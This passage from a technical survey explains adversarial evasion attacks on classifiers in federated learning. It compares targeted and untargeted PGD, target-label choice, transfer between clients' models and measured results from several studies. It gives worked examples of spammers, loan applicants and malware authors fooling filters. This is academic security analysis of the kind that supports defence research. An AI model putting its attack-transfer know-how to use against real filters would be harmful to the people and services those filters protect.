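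Comparing targeted and untargeted success rates is valid only if both rates cover the same inputs. An attacker who wants every message labelled as a receipt has to leave out genuine receipts, which already have that label. If genuine receipts are unusually hard to misclassify, the targeted rate on the remaining messages can be higher than the untargeted rate on all messages.

The relation also concerns the best possible attack, which PGD can fail to find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that untargeted attacks are strictly easier in theory, but that targeting each label in turn sometimes works better in practice. Croce and Hein's formula suggests one reason. When the model is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to one and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the untargeted gradient nearly vanishes and gives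 PGD little information about which direction to move. The gradient for a chosen wrong label $t$ does not vanish, because the factor $(1 - p_t)$ is close to one.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on models that other researchers had defended. They ran their version of PGD both ways on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Targeting nine labels in turn gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 36%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack was usually slightly better. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted attack, which ran nine times per image while the untargeted attack ran five. But every misclassification the targeted attack caused also counts as an untargeted success, so the higher robust accuracy was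 an overestimate.

### Choosing the target

Researchers measuring targeted attacks in general have to choose a target label, whereas a real attacker usually knows which one they want. The choice can change the result from near-total success to near-total failure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes three cases: a random wrong label, the wrong label that is easiest to reach, and the one that is hardest to reach.

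Suppose an image needs a change of size 2 to reach one wrong label, 4 to reach another and 9 to reach a third, and the budget is 5. For this same image and model, the best possible attack succeeds two times in three if the target is chosen at random, always if the target is the easiest label, and never if it is the hardest.

Finding the hardest label means attacking every one, so many researchers use the label with the lowest probability instead. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), for example, uses this label as the target for PGD. Carlini and Wagner's results for an ImageNet classifier show how much the choice of target matters. The table gives success rates and, for their own $\ell_2$ attack, the average size of the successful changes in brackets.

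| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack | 100% (0.32) | 100% (0.96) | 100% (2.22) |

These figures date from 2016 and are for an undefended model that the attacker knew completely. Each attack could also make as large a change as it needed. With a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of 1, for example, the third attack would have done much worse on the least likely target, since the average change it needed was 2.22.

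The one-step attack fails for a different reason. It uses the whole budget in the direction that looked best at the start, and can easily carry the image past the chosen class into another. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found that one-step targeted attacks on ImageNet models succeeded less than 3% of the time, and that larger steps made them less successful. A larger budget cannot weaken the best possible attack, because it still permits every smaller change. Repeated steps let the attacker correct the direction, and in the same study ten steps were enough for a high success rate on every model.

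A researcher who tries every label in turn as the target can report three different success rates. The average over all labels estimates the random-target rate. Counting an image only if the attack succeeds for every label gives the rate for the hardest target, and counting it if the attack succeeds for any label gives the untargeted rate.

The untargeted success rate has to be counted per image. Suppose an attacker can move 40 of 100 images only to label A, and 40 others only to label B. An attacker who tries one label succeeds on 40% of the images, but one who tries both succeeds on 80%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results this way, rather than only the rate of the single best attack.

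An attack can try every wrong label as a target when there are ten classes, but this takes too long with 1,000, so Croce and Hein's attack tries only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which these nine targets failed but others succeeded. The successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score. The success rate measured on a selection of target labels is therefore a lower bound on the untargeted success rate.

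In a grey-box attack, the attacker can rank labels only by their own model's scores. The label easiest to reach on that model may be hard to reach on the victim's.

### A three-class example

Suppose an input is a single number $a$, which starts at 0. The attacker's model assigns three classes the scores $(1,\ 2.0a,\ 1.9a)$, and the victim's model assigns them $(1,\ 1.9a,\ 2.0a)$. Each model predicts the class with the highest score, so both predict class 1 when $a = 0$, which is correct.

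| $a$ | Attacker's scores | Attacker's label | Victim's scores | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Class 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Class 1 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0.80, 0.76 | Class 1 | 1, 0.76, 0.80 | Class 1 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.20, 1.14 | Class 2 | 1, 1.14, 1.20 | Class 3 |
| 10 | 1, 20, 19 | Class 2 | 1, 19, 20 | Class 3 |

With a budget of 0.6, an untargeted attacker raises $a$ to 0.6, because this increases the scores of both wrong classes. An attacker targeting class 2 makes the same change. The victim's model classifies the resulting input as class 3, so the untargeted attack transfers but the attack targeting class 2 does not.

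A larger budget doesn't help an attacker who wants class 2. On the victim's model, $2.0a$ is greater than $1.9a$ for every positive $a$, so class 3 always scores higher than class 2. If $a$ is negative, class 1 scores highest. No value of $a$ makes the victim's model predict class 2, even though its scores at $a = 0.6$ differ from the attacker's by only 0.06.

An attacker who wants class 3 and also raises $a$ to 0.6 would see their surrogate output class 2 and might conclude that the attack has failed. However, the victim's model would output class 3 for the same input. Success on the surrogate is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a targeted attack to succeed on the victim.

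Real inputs have thousands of values rather than one, so an attacker can usually raise one wrong label's score more than another's. Even so, an attacker may aim for one wrong label on a real image and get another from a second model. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) classes this as an untargeted transfer, and notes that targeted transfer on ImageNet is far less successful than untargeted transfer. One team in the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) likewise concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well.

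### Models with two labels

When a model has only two labels, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal and the same PGD update. Since $p_t = 1 - p_y$, any change that raises the loss on the correct label lowers the loss on the other one. The gradients of the two losses therefore point in opposite directions, and the minus sign in the targeted update reverses one of them, so both updates move the input in the same direction.

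The direction of the error still matters. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues use a classifier that labels news articles as fake or legitimate, and they describe an attacker who wants fake articles to pass as legitimate. This attacker gains nothing when the model labels a legitimate article as fake, but an untargeted success rate counts both errors.

In that experiment, FedEM's robust accuracy against other clients was 0.26, so the victims' models gave the wrong label to 74% of the attacked articles. If half of those articles were fake, the success rate on fake articles alone could have been anywhere from 48% to 100%. Someone running a fake-news filter would want to know that rate. Reporting the rate for each true label separately, or attacking only the inputs that a real attacker would alter, would solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detection,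 where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

### Which goal fits which attacker

Untargeted attacks suit an attacker who only needs to avoid one label, such as a spammer who wants a message to reach any folder except spam. They also suit someone who wants to make a model look unreliable. Targeted attacks suit an attacker who benefits from one particular decision.

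*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unqualified customer who wants a loan. The attacker tries to make the model label inputs "lending" when it otherwise would not. Suppose the lender's model can also refer an application to a member of staff. Changing the result from "reject" to "refer" would count as an untargeted success if "reject" was correct, but the customer still wouldn't have the loan.

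Yao and colleagues also define untargeted attacks slightly differently. Their attacker chooses a label $y_u$, takes inputs that the model currently gives that label, and succeeds if the model then gives them any other label. The usual definition is the special case in which $y_u$ is the correct label for those inputs. The difference matters when the model's original label is wrong. If the model had wrongly rejected a qualified loan applicant, an attack that changed the decision to "lending" would correct the mistake but still count as a success under their definition, though not under the usual one.

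The untargeted version describes many filter-evaders well, since they want to escape the label the filter currently gives them. For implementation, the definitions in the paper's threat model are more reliable than its later formulas for the untargeted attack. Some of those formulas print the target label $y_v$ where $y_u$ is clearly intended, and taken literally they would count the wrong outcomes.

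Evading a filter can require a targeted attack. Suppose a malware detector labels each program as benign or as one of several kinds of malware. An attack that changes the label from "trojan" to "worm" succeeds as an untargeted attack, but the detector still blocks the program. To get the program through, the attacker needs a targeted attack that changes the label to "benign".

The set of acceptable labels $T$ makes these cases easier to compare:

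| Attacker | Labels the model can give | Acceptable labels | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer avoiding the spam folder | Personal, work, receipts, spam | Personal, work, receipts | Untargeted |
| Publisher of fake news | Fake, legitimate | Legitimate | Either, on fake articles only |
| Unqualified loan applicant | Lend, refer, reject | Lend | Targeted |
| Malware author | Benign, trojan, worm | Benign | Targeted |

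An attacker may also accept several wrong labels but not all of them. A spammer might accept the personal or work folder but not the receipts folder, which the victim rarely opens. Adding a label to the accepted set $T$ cannot lower the best possible success rate, so this spammer's best rate is at least the rate for either folder alone and at most the untargeted rate.

Research papers often use an altered stop sign as an example of a targeted attack, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this threat is realistic because few people have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Spammers and loan applicants, by contrast, could profit from fooling a model.

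## Why an attack on one client's model works on another's

An attacker tunes an altered input to one model's parameters, but the same input can also fool a different model if the two are similar. Two models that do the same task well must give most ordinary inputs the same labels, and clients in a federation have also shared parameters while training. If the spammer's filter and the dentist's filter separate spam from legitimate mail in much the same way, a message that gets past the first has a good chance of getting past the second. Researchers measure this similarity mainly by comparing where the two models change their labels, or their gradients.

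### Where the boundaries lie

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model switches from one label to another. An evasion attack pushes an input across the boundary of the attacker's model. It transfers if the same push also makes the victim's model mislabel the input.

Kim and colleagues measured how far apart two boundaries are with the inter-boundary distance, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017. Take an input $x$ that both models classify correctly, and a direction $d$ of length one. The distance from $x$ to the boundary of model $h$ in that direction is

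$$N_d(h, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : h(x + \epsilon d) \ne h(x)\}$$

and the inter-boundary distance between the attacker's model $h_A$ and the victim's model $h_V$ is

$$I_d(h_A, h_V, x) = \lvert N_d(h_A, x) - N_d(h_V, x) \rvert$$

Kim and colleagues used two directions. The legitimate direction points from $x$ to the closest data point with a different label. The adversarial direction points from $x$ to an altered version that the attacker's model misclassifies, so it is the more relevant one for attacks. The 2022 version of their study gives these average $\ell_2$ distances for CIFAR-10:

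| Training method | Legitimate direction | Adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 0 |
| FedEM | 9.26 | 10.0 |
| Each client alone | 39.5 | 49.7 |

The FedAvg distances are zero because all the clients have the same model. Attacks transferred best under FedAvg and worst between clients who trained alone, as expected from the distances.

However, inter-boundary distance is only a rough guide to whether an attack transfers. Suppose the attacker can move an input by 4 in the adversarial direction. If the attacker's boundary is at 3.9 and the victim's is at 4.1, they are only 0.2 apart, but the attack fools only the attacker's model. If they are at 1 and 3, they are ten times farther apart, but the attack can fool both models. The average distance can also mislead, as with FedEM, where it is 10.0 even though most of the attacks succeeded with a budget of 4.0. An input that crosses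 both boundaries within the budget has a distance below 4, so a minority of inputs with very large distances probably accounts for the high average.

In a second experiment, on film ratings, the average adversarial distance was 10.21 for clients that trained alone and 0.10 for FedEM clients. Robust accuracy was almost the same for the two groups, at 0.12 and 0.10 respectively.

The inter-boundary distance also does not measure what lies beyond the first boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, plotted the labels that five ImageNet models gave to points on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. The edges of the "anemone fish" regions lined up well. But VGG-16 had a small hole inside its region where it alone gave a wrong label, so an attack that stopped there would fool only that model.

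*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) recommends looking for the input that the surrogate misclassifies with the most confidence, since such inputs are more likely to transfer than ones that barely cross the boundary. This is one reason to use the whole budget rather than stop as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the input.

### The angle between the gradients

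A short derivation shows how the victim's loss depends on the similarity of the two models' gradients. Li and colleagues apply it to federated learning, following Demontis and colleagues. Let $g_A$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the input on the attacker's and victim's models:

$$g_A = \nabla_x L(\theta_A, x, y), \qquad g_V = \nabla_x L(\theta_V, x, y)$$

For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss is approximately linear:

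$$L(\theta_V, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta_V, x, y) + \delta^\top g_V$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_V$, so they choose the $\delta$ that raises the loss most on their own model. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best choice is a step of length $\epsilon$ along their own gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert}$$

Substituting this into the previous line gives the increase in the victim's loss:

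$$\Delta L_V \approx \epsilon\, \frac{g_A^\top g_V}{\lVert g_A \rVert} = \epsilon\, \lVert g_V \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the victim's model exactly would achieve $\epsilon \lVert g_V \rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of the best possible increase that a transfer attack keeps. This cosine is the usual definition of gradient alignment.

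Suppose the input has two numbers, the attacker's gradient is $(3, 4)$, the victim's is $(4, 3)$ and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.1. Both gradients have length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is $24/25 = 0.96$. The victim's loss rises by about 0.48, compared with 0.50 for an attacker who knew the victim's model. If the victim's gradient were $(4, -3)$, the cosine would be zero and the loss would hardly change. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best step follows the signs of the gradient, so the formula is slightly different, but the agreement between the gradients still determines how much of the full-knowledge increase the attacker achieves.

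The formula also includes the size of the victim's gradient. A model whose loss changes steeply with the input is easier to attack from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate's training sample that the victim's model does not share. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, surrogates with better-aligned gradients transferred better, and simpler surrogates usually worked better than complex ones.

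In FedEM, each client's gradient points along a weighted sum of the shared components' gradients, so how well two clients' gradients align depends on their weights. Suppose the three components' gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles. With the weights from the earlier example, 10%, 30% and 60% for the spammer and 70%, 20% and 10% for the dentist, the cosine between the two clients' gradients is 0.38. A spammer who gives every component the same weight gets a cosine of 0.79 without learning anything about the dentist. Real components would overlap because they do related tasks, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

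Kim and colleagues also report a figure called gradient alignment. It cannot be the cosine itself, because it is zero for FedAvg clients, whose identical models have a cosine of one.

The linear formula does not fully explain transfer. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five models were almost at right angles, yet most of their untargeted attacks transferred. One reason is that the formula is reliable only for small changes to the input, and theirs were large, averaging about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another is that even a cosine near zero may help an attack when the input has many dimensions. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the victim's gradient, so a cosine of 0.05 would be nearly twenty times better than chance. Liu and colleagues' models were also trained separately and mostly had different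 architectures, whereas clients in a federation usually have more in common.

### Measuring transfer

A raw success rate mixes several things together, because the attack may have failed on the surrogate, or the victim's model may have been wrong before anyone altered the input. Li and colleagues separate these cases with four sets of test inputs:

- $s_1$: the surrogate classifies the original correctly.
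- $s_2$: the surrogate misclassifies the altered version.
- $s_3$: the victim's model classifies the original correctly.
- $s_4$: the victim's model misclassifies the altered version.

The transfer rate is

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\lvert s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \cap s_4 \rvert}{\lvert s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \rvert}$$

The transfer rate is the percentage of successful attacks on the surrogate that also fool the victim. It counts only inputs that both models classified correctly before the attacker altered them. If 800 of these altered inputs fool the surrogate and 600 of those also fool the victim, the transfer rate is 75%.

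Li and colleagues also report transfer accuracy, the share of all altered inputs that the victim's model classifies correctly. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the transfer rate was 71.94% and the transfer accuracy was 24.28%, so the victim's model misclassified 75.72% of all the altered images. The transfer rate differs from this misclassification rate because the two cover different sets of images.

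The transfer rate is a useful measure for an attacker like the spammer, who can test each message on their own filter and send only those that pass. But it can make a weak attack look dangerous. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 10 images out of 1,000 and 9 of them transfer, the rate is 90% even though the victim is hardly affected.

For a targeted attack, $s_2$ and $s_4$ should contain only the altered inputs that get the attacker's chosen label. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise defines transferability as a conditional probability for both targeted and untargeted attacks, which separates transfer from success on the surrogate.

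These rates are averages. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered input will fool an unseen model. This unpredictability matters much more to a loan applicant who gets one attempt than to a spammer with thousands of recipients.

### How much the clients' class mixes matter

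Clients with similar data should end up with similar models, so attacks should transfer better between them. Xiong and colleagues tried to prove this for FedProx. They measure transferability by the gap between the two models' losses on the altered input $x'$, with a smaller gap meaning better transfer. Their proof has four steps:

1. They assume that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ for each unit of distance between the parameters. The loss gap is therefore at most $\iota \lVert \theta_A - \theta_V \rVert$.
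2. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so this distance is zero at first.
3. At each local training step, any existing distance grows by at most a factor $b$, and the difference between the clients' class mixes adds a little more.
4. Adding up the contributions over $m$ local steps gives the bound.

In a corrected form, the result is

$$\lvert L(\theta_A, x', y) - L(\theta_V, x', y) \rvert \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l, \qquad D = \sum_{c} \lvert p_V(c) - p_A(c) \rvert$$

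Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and victim's data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_l$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model $l$ steps before the last update. The factor $b$ equals $1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the FedProx penalty and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the gradients can change. The bound shrinks with a stronger penalty and grows with more local steps.

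The printed theorem needs two corrections, the first of which is to $D$. Xiong and colleagues write it as the norm of a sum of signed differences between two clients' shares. That sum is always zero because each client's shares add up to one. Suppose the spammer's mail is 50% spam, 30% personal, 10% work and 10% receipts, while the dentist's is 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%. The signed differences are $-0.3$, $0$, $0.3$ and $0$, which add up to zero, while their absolute values add up to 0.6. Xiong and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences in their experiments, so it is presumably what they meant.

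The second correction is to the printed theorem, which adds the class-mix term to the sum over training steps, whereas the proof multiplies them. As printed, the bound can be large even when the clients have identical class mixes. It also does not follow from the proof in general. If both terms are 3, for example, the proof bounds the gap by 9, but the printed theorem bounds it by 6.

The corrected bound is zero when the two clients have the same class mix, which would mean that they have the same model. Real clients hold different examples, so their models differ even then. The proof in effect assumes that examples of the same class produce the same average gradient for every client. It therefore covers hospitals that see different diseases, but not hospitals whose scanners produce different-looking images of the same disease.

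We can't tell from the loss gap alone whether an attack succeeds. If the altered message has a loss of 0.1 on both filters, the gap is zero, but both filters still classify it correctly. If the loss is 3 on the spammer's filter and 8 on the dentist's, the gap is 5, but the attack works even better on the dentist's filter.

The bound guarantees success only if the loss on the attacker's model exceeds the bound by more than $\log C$, where $C$ is the number of possible labels. A model must be wrong when its loss on the correct label exceeds $\log C$, because the probability of that label is then below $1/C$ and some other label must have a higher one. For a two-label spam filter, $\log 2$ is about 0.69. Suppose the spammer's filter gives the correct label a probability of 5%, which is a loss of 3.0. If the bound on the gap is 1, the loss on the dentist's filter is at least 2.0 and the message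 gets through. If the bound is 2.5, the loss on the dentist's filter could be as low as 0.5, in which case the filter would give spam a 61% probability and catch the message.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, support the general idea. The attack success rate fell as the distance between the clients' parameters grew, and the loss gap tended to increase with $D$. The Spearman coefficient between the loss gap and $D$ was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, which indicates a moderate relationship. This coefficient is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other and 0 if there is no consistent trend. Undefended clients still had little protection when the data were non-IID, as their models classified fewer than 1% of the attacked images correctly.

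Li and colleagues studied whether skewed data across the whole federation protect the shared model from a surrogate trained on pooled data. With a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, the transfer rate rose with the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ (Spearman coefficient 0.59), so it was lower when the data were more skewed. With a smaller network, the transfer rate had no significant relationship with $\alpha$ (0.07). When they varied the maximum number of classes per client, the transfer rate rose with that number for both networks.

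Their theorem gives weaker support than these experiments. It sets a lower bound on the expected cosine between the gradients. This bound falls as the data become more skewed, but the cosine itself can stay the same. The proof also assumes a simple quadratic model, for which the cosine between the input gradients equals the cosine between the parameters. Neural networks do not generally have this property.

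### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

Liu and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted attacks in 2016. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their models classified correctly, and gave each one a target label unrelated to its content. When they crafted untargeted examples on one model and tested them on another, between 61% and 95% fooled the second model. When they did the same with targeted examples, the second model gave the target label to between 0% and 4% of them.

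The plots by Liu and colleagues suggest why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. The models agreed closely about where the correct label's region ended, which is all an untargeted attack needs. A targeted attack also needs them to agree about which labels lie beyond it, and they agreed much less about that. Just outside the region, three of the models switched to the same wrong label, "orange", but further away the labels differed even between models with similar architectures. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plotted plane, so an attacker who searched only there could not reach most target labels.

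Attacks can also overfit to the surrogate, as *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) suggests. Recent untargeted results from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, show the effect clearly. They crafted examples on a ResNet-50 network and tested them on others:

| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT (a transformer) |
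|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a refined ten-step method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but reduced it on the other two models. This is a problem for a targeted attacker, because one step rarely produces the chosen label even on the surrogate (see the previous section). In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

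*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) also points out that the gradient shrinks during a targeted attack. When the surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 99%, the factor $(1 - p_t)$ in the gradient is 0.01. Further steps then have little gradient to follow, even though the victim's model may still be far from giving that label.

The loss-gap bound suggests a similar asymmetry, because its argument works for any label. An untargeted attacker can make up for a large gap by raising the loss on their own model as far as the budget allows, since the loss has no upper limit. A targeted attacker needs the victim's loss on the chosen label to be low. A loss below 0.69 guarantees success, since the label then has a probability above one half. But the loss on the attacker's own model cannot go below zero, so if the gap could be larger than 0.69, the bound cannot guarantee success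 on the victim, however low the attacker's own loss is. A targeted attack may still succeed without this guarantee.

Targeted examples can still transfer, however. Liu and colleagues also crafted examples on four models at once and tested them on the fifth. With somewhat larger changes to the images, the fifth model gave 11% to 46% of the examples the chosen label. An input that four models all place in the target class is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of a single model.

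More recent methods search for inputs that would stay in the target class if the boundaries moved slightly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) moves the altered image towards flatter regions, where the loss changes little between nearby points, and reports better targeted transfer with almost no extra computation. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks local regions of the image as well as the whole image.

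These experiments mostly used models from separate training runs. The models of two clients in a federation have more in common, so targeted attacks should transfer between them more often than the 0% to 4% in Liu and colleagues' early tests. With plain FedAvg, both clients have the same model, so any targeted attack that succeeds on the attacker's copy also succeeds on the victim's.

### When the attacker has no data from the target class

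With non-IID data, an attacker may have no examples of the target class. Suppose the spammer wants messages to land in the receipts folder but has never received a receipt. What follows is inferred from how the training methods work, not measured.

With FedAvg, the gap in the spammer's data does not matter after training, because other clients' receipts have trained the shared model and the spammer has a copy of it. FedEM is similar, because the spammer has every component. The spammer's own weights may favour components that are poor at recognising receipts, but they can change the weights on their copy.

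Local fine-tuning, however, would probably make the spammer's filter a poor surrogate for the target "receipts". Each time the filter trains on a message that is not a receipt, the cross-entropy loss pushes down its score for "receipts", and no example pushes it back up. The spammer could avoid this by keeping the global model from before fine-tuning and attacking that instead.

With FedRep, the spammer's private final layer has never learned to recognize receipts, and there is no shared final layer to use instead. The spammer would need a few receipts from elsewhere, either to train a new final layer or to find out which features the altered message should imitate.

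The attacker in Li and colleagues' study is in the worst position, with data but no access to the model. A surrogate trained without receipts has no useful gradient towards the receipt class. The attacker would have to collect receipts from outside the federation, and outside data produced weaker surrogates in that study.

The closest experiment is outside federated learning. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues design targeted attacks for cases where the attacker's and victim's models may share no labels or training data. They first work out which of the attacker's classes correspond to which of the victim's, then use those correspondences to craft the attack. Similarly, a spammer whose model has no class for receipts might aim for a class it does have, such as order confirmations, if the victim's filter tends to classify those as receipts.

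An untargeted attacker avoids the problem because they need only the gradient for the correct label. A researcher could measure the effect of a missing class by removing one class from the attacker's data, retraining the federation, and comparing the targeted success rate for that class before and after.

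## Measured attacks by one client on others

Experiments on attacks between clients differ mainly in what the attacker has. Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues let the attacker use its own trained model. In *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), the attacker also has the global models it received in earlier rounds. In Li and colleagues' study, the attacker has only training data and must build a surrogate model from it.

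| Study | Attacker's surrogate | Clients | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Own model | 40 on CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 4.0 or 4.5 | Untargeted, plus one small targeted test |
| Darzi and colleagues | Own model and earlier global models | 3 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | Untargeted |
| Xiong and colleagues | Own model | 10 or 100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Untargeted |
| Li and colleagues | New model trained on some clients' data | Usually 100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Untargeted |

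The perturbation budgets differ between studies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, less than half of what Kim and colleagues allowed. A lower robust accuracy in one study than in another may therefore reflect a larger budget rather than a weaker model.

### Attacks from the client's own model

Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 40 clients, giving each a different mix of classes. They sorted the classes into three groups and drew each client's share of each group from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.4. The clients trained MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. After training, one client altered images from its own test set with ten steps of PGD and sent them to another client.

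In the 2023 version of the study, FedAvg clients classified none of the attacked images correctly. FedEM clients got 13% right, and clients that had trained alone got 33% right. Personalisation therefore helped a little, but FedEM clients did only slightly better than random guessing among ten classes, which would be right 10% of the time.

Kim and colleagues report similar patterns on two other datasets, which differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that affect what a successful attack means. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided among clients more realistically than the artificial CIFAR-10 split. The model has to identify whether the person is smiling, is male, wears glasses and wears a hat, which gives 16 possible labels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gets any one of the four attributes wrong, such as classifying a smiling person as not smiling.

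The other dataset contains the fake and legitimate news articles mentioned earlier. BERT, a language model, converts each article into a list of numbers, which the clients' classifier then labels. PGD alters these numbers rather than the words. A publisher of fake news would have to write an article that BERT converts into the altered numbers, and there may be no such article. FedEM clients misclassified 74% of the attacked articles, but this figure is better read as a measure of the classifier's weakness than as a forecast of how many fake articles would get through.

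The supplement to the 2023 version adds CIFAR-100, divided among 50 clients. The external attacker in these experiments used a model trained separately from the federation. The figures are average accuracies, with standard deviations across clients in brackets.

| Training method | Clean | Attacked by another client | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.31 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.02 (0.01) |
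| FedEM | 0.34 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Each client alone | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.04 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.05) |

The three methods rank in the same order on this harder task as on CIFAR-10, but the gap between FedEM and training alone is one percentage point, well within the variation between clients. Kim and colleagues nonetheless see the same trade-off, in which clients who share less gain robustness and lose accuracy. Every undefended model failed almost completely against every attacker.

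### How much does being an insider help?

The 2022 version of the study gives a clearer comparison between internal and external attackers on CIFAR-10. Its figures should not be combined with those from 2023 because the settings differ. The 2022 version used a budget of 4.0 and a step size of 0.05, compared with 4.5 and 0.01 in the later one, and the FedAvg model's clean accuracy was 0.81 rather than 0.93. Within the 2022 version, the results were:

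| Training method | Clean | Attacked by another client | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| FedEM | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Each client alone | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Taking part in the federation gave the attacker an advantage of 15 percentage points against FedAvg clients and 13 against FedEM clients, but none against clients who trained alone. This is expected, since an attacker who shares nothing with its victims is in the same position as an outsider.

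The outsider also fooled the FedAvg model 85% of the time, despite never having seen it. Excluding malicious clients would therefore not be enough to protect an undefended model. Leaving the federation is also unattractive, since clients who trained alone misclassified almost half of their ordinary images. On the film ratings, training alone did not even make clients secure, since their robust accuracy was 12%, below the 20% that random guessing among the five groups would achieve.

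Robust accuracy has a weakness in these comparisons, because the victim may have misclassified some of the attacker's images before the attacker altered them. For example, a client that trained alone on images of almost nothing but cats and trucks would probably misclassify a frog even if no one had altered the image. The 62% error rate for clients who trained alone therefore includes mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

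Other features of the experiment probably favor FedEM. The data came from three underlying groups, and FedEM had three components, so the method's main assumption was true by design. Real clients' data may not divide so neatly. In the 2022 version, Kim and colleagues also focused on clients whose data differed greatly, which should make attacks harder to transfer between them.

### Fine-tuning, collusion and stronger attackers

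Local fine-tuning makes clients' models drift apart, so it should make attacks transfer less well. Kim and colleagues support this in the 2022 version, where clients fine-tuned a shared model for several rounds and robust accuracy against other clients kept rising. Clean accuracy rose at first, then fell as the models overfitted. The clients had already trained this shared model on attacked images as a defence, so the effect on an undefended model could be smaller or larger. Fine-tuning made little difference to models that were already personalised.

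A client who fine-tunes for this protection has to decide when to stop, because clean accuracy peaks early, while robust accuracy is still rising. An attacker can also avoid much of the effect by using the shared model from before fine-tuning, which may be closer to the victim's model than the attacker's own fine-tuned model is.

The experiment with colluding clients suggests that an attacker can do better against FedEM than the main results indicate. Each colluder used a single FedEM component, and one client could do the same with its own copies of all three. The attacker in the main experiment used only their own weighted mixture of the components, so the 13% robust accuracy from 2023 would probably be lower against an attacker who also used the components individually.

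### A small targeted test

All the results so far come from untargeted attacks. The 2022 version includes a small test of targeted attacks on FEMNIST, the collection of handwritten characters. Clients shared two, three or four layers of the network, and an attacker tried to make other clients' models give a chosen label.

| Shared layers | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
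| 4 | 0.90 |

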